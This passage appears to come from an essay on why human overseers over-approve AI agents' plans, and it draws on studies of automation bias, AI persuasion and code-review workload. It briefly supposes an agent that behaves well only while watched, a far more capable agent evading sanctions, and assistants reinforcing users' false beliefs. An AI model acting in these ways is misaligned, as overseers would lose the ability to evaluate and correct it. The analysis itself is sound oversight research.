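A related dispute concerns trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the common view that scientists who depend on work they can't assess need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that researchers don't need to trust the system itself if they have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context in question. Its example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. The reply is a good one for AlphaFold2 because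 biologists can compare its predictions with shapes they have measured, but the hospital has no comparable measurement of the best plan.

### What a track record cannot establish

An agent with a perfect record may still fail occasionally. If an agent fails at a rate p and its cases are independent, the chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set the usual 95% upper bound on p at the value for which this chance is 5%, which is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, because an agent that failed at that rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of such a record. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases without a failure.

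The hospital gets only one new plan a week. After a year without a failed plan, the bound is still 5.6%. It would take 19 years to reach 1,000 plans and almost 600 years to reach 30,000. Individual bookings accumulate much faster, but a plan can fail even when each booking in it is sound, for example if it leaves no spare beds for an outbreak of flu.

These bounds also assume that future cases will resemble past ones, which may not hold when a hard winter follows a mild one. If the supplier replaces the model inside the agent, most of the record describes the old model's behavior. An agent that behaved well only while people were checking it closely would have the same record as one that always behaved well.

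Deference can make the record less informative, because an overseer who simply approves the agent's answers produces no disagreements to count. Suppose the accuracy of the agent in the earlier example fell from 98% to 80%. It would then disagree with the overseer in 26% of cases instead of about 12%, an early warning that something was wrong. The overseer could preserve this warning by writing down an answer before seeing the agent's, even if they always deferred afterwards. But people have little incentive to keep doing this if their answers never change anything.

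### Doctors and central banks

A natural objection is that people already defer to experts they can't check. Few patients could assess a surgeon's technique, and few legislators could set interest rates. If deferring to these experts is reasonable, it might seem reasonable to defer to an AI agent in the same way.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, answers that people who trust a doctor or a pilot are also trusting the profession, the employer and the law, which can investigate misconduct and end a career. A surgeon knows this before operating, whereas an AI agent has no career to lose. DeBardeleben accepts that firms can be liable for what their systems do, as they are for autopilots and medical devices. But he argues that this liability takes effect mainly after the event, unless it leads the firm to set limits and arrange for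 records before the agent acts. The difference in accountability is real, but it doesn't show that deferring to an agent is unreasonable. Autopilots have no careers to lose either, and extensive testing can make up for much of the missing accountability.

Rost makes a more ambitious argument: theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. For example, a central bank publishes its minutes (transparency), its leaders justify their decisions to the legislature (answerability), and politicians can replace them (sanctions). If the minutes are vague, the hearings and appointments can still constrain the bank. But all three checks require somebody who can evaluate the bank's performance. If an AI agent were so much more capable than its overseers that they could no longer evaluate its performance,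 Rost expects all three checks to fail together.

Several checks can miss far fewer bad decisions if they fail independently than if they fail together. Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision 20% of the time. All three miss it in 0.8% of cases if they fail independently, compared with 20% if they all rely on the same ability and fail together.

Rost is right that these checks all depend on overseers being able to evaluate the agent. Published reasons are of little use to people who can't assess them, and a hearing achieves little if the questioners can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But his conclusion that the checks fail under radical asymmetry is partly true by definition, because he calls an asymmetry radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the checks. The important question is whether a given agent has reached that point, and a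 bed planner almost certainly hasn't. Sanctions are also more robust than the other two checks. If complaints doubled, the board could cancel the planner's contract without understanding any of its allocations. Rost acknowledges that sanctions are the most tractable of the three, and mainly doubts whether they would work on a far more capable agent that might evade them.

Overseers don't need expertise comparable to that of the expert they oversee. Legislators rely on staff economists to evaluate a central bank, and a hospital board can rely on an experienced planner. These arrangements require an independent party who can evaluate the work and whom the overseers have good reason to believe. The comparison with doctors and central banks therefore supports deference to AI agents as long as such people exist, and supports it much less once they don't.

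At that point the evaluator would have to be another AI system, a possibility Rost does not analyze. He assumes a single agent because that is the simplest case, though he accepts that several systems with different objectives might check one another. Assuming a single agent makes his conclusion look more general than it is, since a hospital can buy agents from more than one supplier. A second agent would at least give the board the rival expert that Goldman's method requires. But it would restore the missing check only if its errors were independent enough of the first agent's, and the board would still have to choose between the two when they disagreed.

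### Why knowing best does not settle who decides

Even if the agent is reliable enough to deserve the board's deference, it doesn't follow that the agent, or the company behind it, has a right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than a patient about what should happen, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

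Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund argues that any justification for it must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which excludes, for example, the view of people who simply want to dominate others. So even if one religion is true and its leaders know what should be done, they may not rule over people who reasonably doubt that they know it. Estlund still thinks competence matters, because if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election. His model is the jury, whose verdict has moral force even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts and reasonable people can all accept that they do.

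The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argued that majorities also give orders, often without knowing better, and that a panel of economists that blocked a tariff would be protecting consumers from the majority. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities and expert panels both boss people, and that some bosses are legitimate. He claims only that knowing best is not enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

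Caplan's position is close to the instrumentalist defence of rule by the more competent, which Rost considers the strongest case for AI in government. On this view, an institution is legitimate to the extent that it produces just outcomes. The argument has some force in the hospital, where patients would have a serious complaint if they waited longer because the board insisted on drawing up its own plans. But an instrumentalist needs an independent way to tell whether the outcomes are better, and that is hardest to find where the capability gap is widest. The argument therefore supports the agent only as far as people can verify its results. Even then, it mainly supports using the agent's plans, which the board can do while keeping its right to stop them.

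On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, uncontrolled power over others already counts as domination, so the right to reject plans matters only if people can use it. A bed planner hardly dominates the board if the board can switch it off, but the patients are more exposed. Rost points out that people can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. If neither the board nor the patients can tell, the right protects nobody, and the uncontrolled power may belong to whoever chose the agent's targets. If that is a manager, the usual republican remedies still work, such as replacing officials and narrowing mandates. Rost doubts that they would work if the domination came from the capability gap itself.

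The public also seems to distinguish good performance from control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom using short descriptions of human or AI decision-making on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Descriptions that emphasised efficiency gains from AI increased people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. When the descriptions drew attention to decisions that people couldn't understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and sense of control fell sharply. The findings suggest that better results alone would not satisfy people who care about control, though findings about attitudes can't establish who has a right to decide.

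In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court held that judges could consider a score from the risk-assessment tool COMPAS but could not let it determine the sentence. In Rost's reading, the court implicitly accepted Estlund's point that accurate predictions would not give the tool a right to settle someone's liberty. The compromise was workable partly because COMPAS was not very accurate. Later research found it no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information, so judges had good reason to form their own view. If a tool were right in 99% of its disagreements with judges, a judge who overruled it would usually be wrong about the risk, but one who never overruled it would in practice be letting it determine sentences. Sentencing also requires a moral judgment about how much risk justifies a longer sentence, and a judge has no reason to defer to a risk score on that question.

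### Can people set the ends and leave the means to agents?

One proposal is that people decide what to aim for and agents work out how to achieve it. Central banks work roughly this way when elected politicians set an inflation target and leave interest rates to the bank. The proposal is attractive because it lets people defer on technical questions while keeping authority over values.

Suppose the hospital has 40 hours of operating time next week, and the board has told the agent to reduce the average wait. A cataract operation takes half an hour and a hip replacement takes two hours, so the agent can treat 80 cataract patients or 20 hip patients. Since each patient counts equally in the average, it fills the week with cataract operations. If enough new cataract patients keep arriving, it will do the same the following week. The agent's choice determines whose care the hospital delays, although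 the board thinks of it as a choice of means.

The board might have stated its goal better by asking the agent to reduce suffering, but the agent would then need to know how bad a month of hip pain is compared with a month of poor sight. If it is w times as bad, treating the 20 hip patients does more good only when 20w is greater than 80, which means w is above 4. At 3.9, every hip patient waits, and at 4.1, every cataract patient does. Unless the board has chosen w, the plan's most important decision depends on a number no board member has seen.

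The board could choose some of these numbers in advance, and for common conflicts it should. But one week's plan contains many conflicts, and people often discover what they think only when they see a particular case. They may also object to how a plan meets its targets. An agent could free up beds by discharging patients at three in the morning, or fill the Christmas shifts by always asking the two nurses who never refuse. The board would be right to reject such a plan even if it met every target the board had set.

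The proposal works better for some choices than for others, and Estlund's condition helps to show which. Everyone in the hospital could accept that the agent is better at fitting nurses to shifts. But reasonable people disagree about whether hip or eye patients should come first, and skill at scheduling doesn't make anyone an authority on that. The agent could return such choices to the board as two plans, noting who would wait under each. The board's nine members couldn't have drawn up either plan, but they are as well qualified as anyone to choose between them. They would still depend on the agent, or on the people who configured it, to recognise which of its thousands of choices raise such a question.

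## Psychological pressures to defer

A board that trusted its agent only as far as the evidence justified would approve most plans, refuse a few, and re-examine a plan when it disagreed with the agent. According to premise 3, real boards approve more plans than this, partly for psychological reasons. The claim is hard to test because an approval looks the same whether the member has good reason to trust the agent or has stopped thinking.

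### Different routes to the same approval

Aviation researchers first described automation bias. A hospital board member shows it if she reads in the ward's own figures that beds are short but approves an AI agent's plan anyway because she trusts its higher bed count. Complacency is reduced monitoring, so a complacent member would not have opened the ward's figures.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before they have formed their own. They also report that users take ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Fluency plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

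An authority gradient is a difference in standing that silences the junior party. The term comes from aviation. At Tenerife in 1977, the flight engineer of a KLM jumbo jet asked whether another aircraft was still on the runway. The captain dismissed the question and continued the take-off, and the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people. A hospital board is formally senior to its AI agent, but a board member who used to be a ward nurse may still feel that questioning a plan that has produced good results for a year would only expose her ignorance.

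Cognitive surrender, a newer term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces the person's own intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a particular task, such as a long multiplication, and continue reasoning with the result.

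| Pressure | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A member gives too little weight to evidence against the plan | Members miss faults that they catch when working without the agent |
| Complacency | A member stops looking | After a run of good plans, members open almost no records and miss planted faults |
| Anchoring | A member's own estimate starts from the agent's | Even a first figure that members know to be arbitrary shifts their estimates |
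| Trust in fluent language | Style passes for accuracy | The same plan wins more approvals when somebody rewrites it in better prose |
| Authority gradient | Doubts go unspoken | Members write doubts in anonymous notes that nobody raises in the meeting |
| Cognitive surrender | A member adopts the answer without working on the question | Members can't give a reason for approving, and are as confident in bad plans as in good ones |

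An overseer who defers to an AI agent for good reasons might check its work less as its record improved, but she would still check sometimes. She could say which past results she was relying on, and she wouldn't defer more just because the agent's prose was better. If she could never have spotted a fault on her own, her approval of a faulty plan is no evidence of bias, so a good experiment needs to measure how people perform without the agent's advice.

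### Wrong answers in a reasoning test

Shaw and Nave's experiments include that comparison, using seven short problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10p. It costs 5p, which anyone can check in a few seconds.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered the problems in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult an AI assistant running GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 46% right, while those with the assistant got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half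 of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence, since it reflects answers that people would have got right by themselves. If the assistant had no effect on problems where people didn't consult it, its mistakes lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the problems where they did.

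These people were not clearly unreasonable to defer. They received no feedback, and many of them probably knew that ChatGPT is usually good at short problems. Deferring even helped slightly, since people with the assistant got about 51% of the answers right across both right and wrong advice, roughly five points more than people without it. But their confidence was 12 points higher, and it did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

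The third experiment, with 450 people online, is a better test of premise 3. Shaw and Nave told about half of them after each problem whether their answer was right, and gave them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. This group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without feedback or payment, but still followed the other 58%. Someone who has just seen an assistant fail on several easy problems has good reason to check its next answer, and these people had time to do so. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them less selective about which advice to follow.

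People differed a great deal. In the first experiment, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better. They argue that it differs from automation bias because deliberation stops altogether, but they measured answers and confidence, which don't show whether someone was deliberating. Automation bias would therefore explain the results about equally well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also did not test whether an assistant's humanlike manner causes the effect.

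*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. This related finding may matter more to a board, because a member who adopts the agent's answer instead of saying "I don't know" gives the board no reason to get a second opinion.

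### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Volunteers solving puzzles for small sums have little reason to be careful. Doctors have training and a duty to their patients, but they too sometimes accepted computer errors, even before language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs in a tenth.

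*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
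|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct cases could not justify this much deference. By the method used earlier for the hospital's bounds, ten cases without a failure are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. The radiologists could also see the images themselves, and they gave that independent evidence too little weight. However, the experiment did not involve a working AI tool, and a product that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases would probably not last long in a real clinic.

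In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomised trial of AI-trained doctors using ChatGPT-4o, whose advice they could ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors in Pakistan, who each worked through six written cases. Half received advice with no errors, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

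The trial shows that trained doctors do not reliably catch a language model's mistakes. But it compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without advice, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice. Bad advice would not have reduced the accuracy of a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct advice improved accuracy a great deal, and incorrect advice pushed it significantly below that baseline.

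These effects would undo the most useful policy for an overseer who is less accurate than the agent, which is to look more closely when they disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the agent and the overseer disagreed 116 times, and only the overseer was right in 18 of those cases. Suppose that seeing the agent's answer first leads the overseer to abandon a different view four times out of five, regardless of who is right. Only about 23 disagreements would then come to light, including fewer than four of those 18, so the hospital would lose most of these warnings without anyone having decided to give them up.

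### When a reliable system begins to fail

Overseers are supposed to notice when something changes. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided people through an unfamiliar building. An alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 participants followed the robot and ignored the door they had come in through, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. They may have assumed that nobody would put a dangerous robot in an experiment, which would make their behaviour more reasonable than it looks.

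In the Volvo test, almost 30% of drivers let the car hit an object, which is harder to explain as inattention. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports that drivers crashed with their eyes on the object and their hands on the wheel, having expected the car to deal with it. A board could likewise watch its agent closely, reading every summary, and still not be ready to intervene.

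Spatola found a similar problem with chatbots in *The Efficiency-Accountability Tradeoff in AI Integration* (2024). People took reasoning tests with a chatbot's help, and those who received direct answers came to rely on it more than those who received instructions. When the chatbot later began making mistakes, the people used to direct answers did worse. The hospital's agent supplies a finished plan, which is closer to a direct answer than to an instruction. None of these experiments lasted long, however, and an institution that works with an agent for years has more time both to learn its weaknesses and to stop looking for them.

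### Persuasion by the agent

Unlike the pressures described so far, which arise in the overseer, persuasion comes from the agent, whose words change what the overseer believes. It can affect even an overseer who reads every page and weighs every argument, so closer attention may not protect them. The agent needn't be trying to win approval. If its supplier tries several formats for the weekly summary and keeps the one that customers approve most often, the summary may become persuasive without anyone intending it.

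*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

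| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Without restrictions, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than the coached debaters.

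The likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could hardly tell how much of what they heard was false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up. A board member faces the same difficulty if an AI agent can give her 37 reasons for a plan and she has time to check only three.

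In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model increased donations by about 21p per person and the canvassers by about 7p.

Among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter for an election campaign, but an agent proposing a weekly plan needs the board's support only until Thursday's vote, and it can make its case again the following week.

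The persuasion experiments also presented only one side. In the debate experiments described earlier, persuasive AI debaters helped judges reach the truth because each debater had an opponent motivated to expose weak arguments. The hospital's agent has no opponent unless the board arranges one. However, the participants in the persuasion experiments were members of the public, and many had no settled view on the policies they discussed. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller with people who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Doctors on a hospital board may be even harder to persuade about their own wards.

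### Conversations that people rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that overseers often either don't notice an unhealthy dependence on an AI system or don't mind it. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values.

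Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had taken actions they regretted or disowned. Some users, for instance, had sent a partner a message that Claude drafted and then said the message wasn't them.

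In the moderate and severe cases, false beliefs usually came from Claude endorsing what users already thought, and less often from Claude inventing something. Users also asked it for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and rarely pushed back. Some treated it as an authority, most often an expert or mentor, with phrases such as "you know better than me". This was much less common than signs of vulnerability, but where it occurred, the risk was more likely to have led to actual distortion.

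Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where users had made value judgements or taken actions that they often went on to regret. This pattern makes sense, because people who believe something false don't know that it is false. A board's satisfaction with its agent is therefore weak evidence that the board is still judging the plans for itself.

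These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Training models on such ratings might reinforce the pattern. But when the researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score replies in training, selecting the replies it scored highest did little to increase or reduce the problem. The study is only indirect evidence about institutions, since most of the worrying conversations concerned private life. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and they compare it to a patient's reliance on a doctor.

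### When people resist advice

People also ignore machines they ought to follow. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Doctors can also be slow to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

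Algorithm aversion and automation bias can exist in the same institution. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see the algorithm's errors, whereas Dratsch's radiologists did not learn which suggestions were wrong. If visibility explains the difference, people may trust an agent too little or too much because they judge it by the mistakes they notice. A hospital board might lose faith in a very good agent after it books one nurse onto two wards, but go on trusting it for years while it postpones the same few patients.

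Some experiments have found no automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information counted against the prediction. The third study used civil servants and had the same result. These findings are good evidence against a special tendency to defer to algorithms in that setting, but weaker evidence against premise 3, because a board that defers too readily to any confident expert will also defer too readily to an AI agent.

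In the second study, participants followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had recently made them more careful. If a board overseeing an agent accepted advice selectively in this way, it would examine the plans that surprised it and approve those that matched its assumptions with little scrutiny, so it would be least likely to catch mistakes it shared with the agent.

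Expertise is the best-supported protection. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee doctors, found that more advanced training was associated with about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias, though the sample was too small to estimate the effect precisely. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues write that experts rely too much on AI when they work slightly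 outside their field, as when a software developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

### Agents that far exceed their users

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that participants could have done themselves, so it is uncertain how far it applies to an agent much more capable than its overseers. Expertise may protect such overseers less. A senior radiologist resisted a bad suggestion by judging the mammogram herself, but no member of the hospital board can independently work out the best allocation of beds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to check. This is partly sensible, because they have less of their own judgement to rely on, so it doesn't show that the bias itself grows with the capability gap.

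Deference is also excessive less often when the agent is more capable. If an agent is right 99.9% of the time and its overseers approve everything, they defer wrongly in at most one case in a thousand. Errors were far more common in the experiments, where GPT-4o was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's problems and the fake AI product was wrong on 12 of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms. A bias that does great damage at those error rates would do much less with a more accurate agent, at least until the agent made a mistake with very serious consequences.

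Rare errors are harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the same holds when people review an agent's plans, experiments in which the agent errs often underestimate how often overseers will miss the occasional mistake of an excellent agent.

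Board members may defer more or less than participants in a laboratory do. They have days to read a plan, they can consult one another, and patients' lives depend on the result. Payment and feedback reduced deference in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, so high stakes may reduce it too. But the board may not learn for months, if ever, that a plan was poor, and members also have to worry about workload and blame. The published trials used AI models that are older and less capable than current ones, and no experiment has followed a board through several years of working with an agent.

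The hospital could test whether its board defers to the agent by using choices on which the agent has no special authority. For example, when hip patients and eye patients compete for the same operating time, the agent could present two plans, and the hospital could randomly choose which one to label "recommended". A random label would give members no good reason to prefer either plan, so if their votes followed it, the board would be letting the agent choose between patients as well as schedule them.

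## Organisational pressures to approve

A reviewer with none of the biases described above could still approve too many proposals. She might not have time to read what she signs, or she might expect more trouble from blocking a good proposal than from approving a bad one. These pressures come from how an institution organises her job, so premise 3 could hold even in a hospital that hired only careful sceptics.

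The hospital's board votes once a week, but suppose the agent also proposes changes during the day, such as moving a patient to another ward or swapping two nurses' shifts. A senior nurse has to approve each change before it takes effect.

### More proposals than one person can read

The nurse has six hours a day to review proposals and a proper review takes ten minutes, so she can do 36 a day. If the agent sends her 400, she can review 9% of them properly or spend 54 seconds on each. In 54 seconds she can notice a double booking, but she doesn't have time to ring the ward and ask about the patient.

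Suppose eight of the 400 proposals are faulty. If she reviews 36 at random and spots every fault in them, she will catch fewer than one faulty proposal a day on average. If she instead picks the 36 that seem riskiest, and they include half of the faulty ones, she will catch four. Sorting by risk helps a lot, but somebody has to know in advance which kinds of change are risky.

The hospital would need 12 reviewers to give every proposal ten minutes. It probably bought the agent to save staff time, and 12 reviewers could easily cost more than the planners it used to employ. A faster agent makes this worse because it produces proposals more quickly without making them quicker to review.

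In management research, the span of control is the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero apply the idea to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), asking how many a human expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. The answer depends on the work, since critical tasks justify closer and more expensive supervision than routine ones. Suppose each agent needs a decision every 20 minutes and a sound decision takes five minutes. One person can then keep up with four agents. Someone running sixteen, as more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers did by mid-October, would face 80 minutes of decisions every 20 minutes. The example doesn't show that those researchers are overloaded, because their agents may need much less attention.

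In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. They warn that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. The hospital might therefore see the same good results for months after its nurse stopped reading properly. Similarly, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole list an overloaded superior among the conditions that give human subordinates more real authority.

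### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on workload comes from software. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

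| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, and each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

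Reviewers seem to have had less time for everything, rather than too much trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. The comparison is weaker for the last months of the study, because by then about 90% of pull requests carried the label.

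The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence that code quality didn't suddenly collapse.

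The high merge rate and flat share of reverts are much weaker evidence that people were still reviewing well. Lenient reviewers can produce a high merge rate, as can good code. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays flat, and at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, reverts per developer had risen about 1.4-fold. Bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. None of the measures covers serious incidents or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

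The rates could also have stayed flat because much of the earlier reviewing had never caught anything, or because the automated reviewers did it just as well. The study therefore shows a large fall in human scrutiny but does not establish that the fall was a mistake. Premise 3 is that people approve more than the track record warrants, so it depends on the fall having been a mistake.

Studies of other projects have mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the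 review rate fell below 30% across all the projects, and to a quarterly median of 40% in a fixed group of active projects. Their rate was only about 50% before agents were in use, so their work already got less review than most.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person together with an AI system closed without explicit review. Those from developers who owned little of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although careful reviewers would check them more closely. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments than human ones. They also merged faster, perhaps because people gave the agents smaller and better-defined jobs.

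### Approving one request after another

Many agents ask permission before they act. These requests can become so frequent that users no longer pay close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The fatigue is psychological, but the organisation that designs or configures the agent decides how many requests people get.

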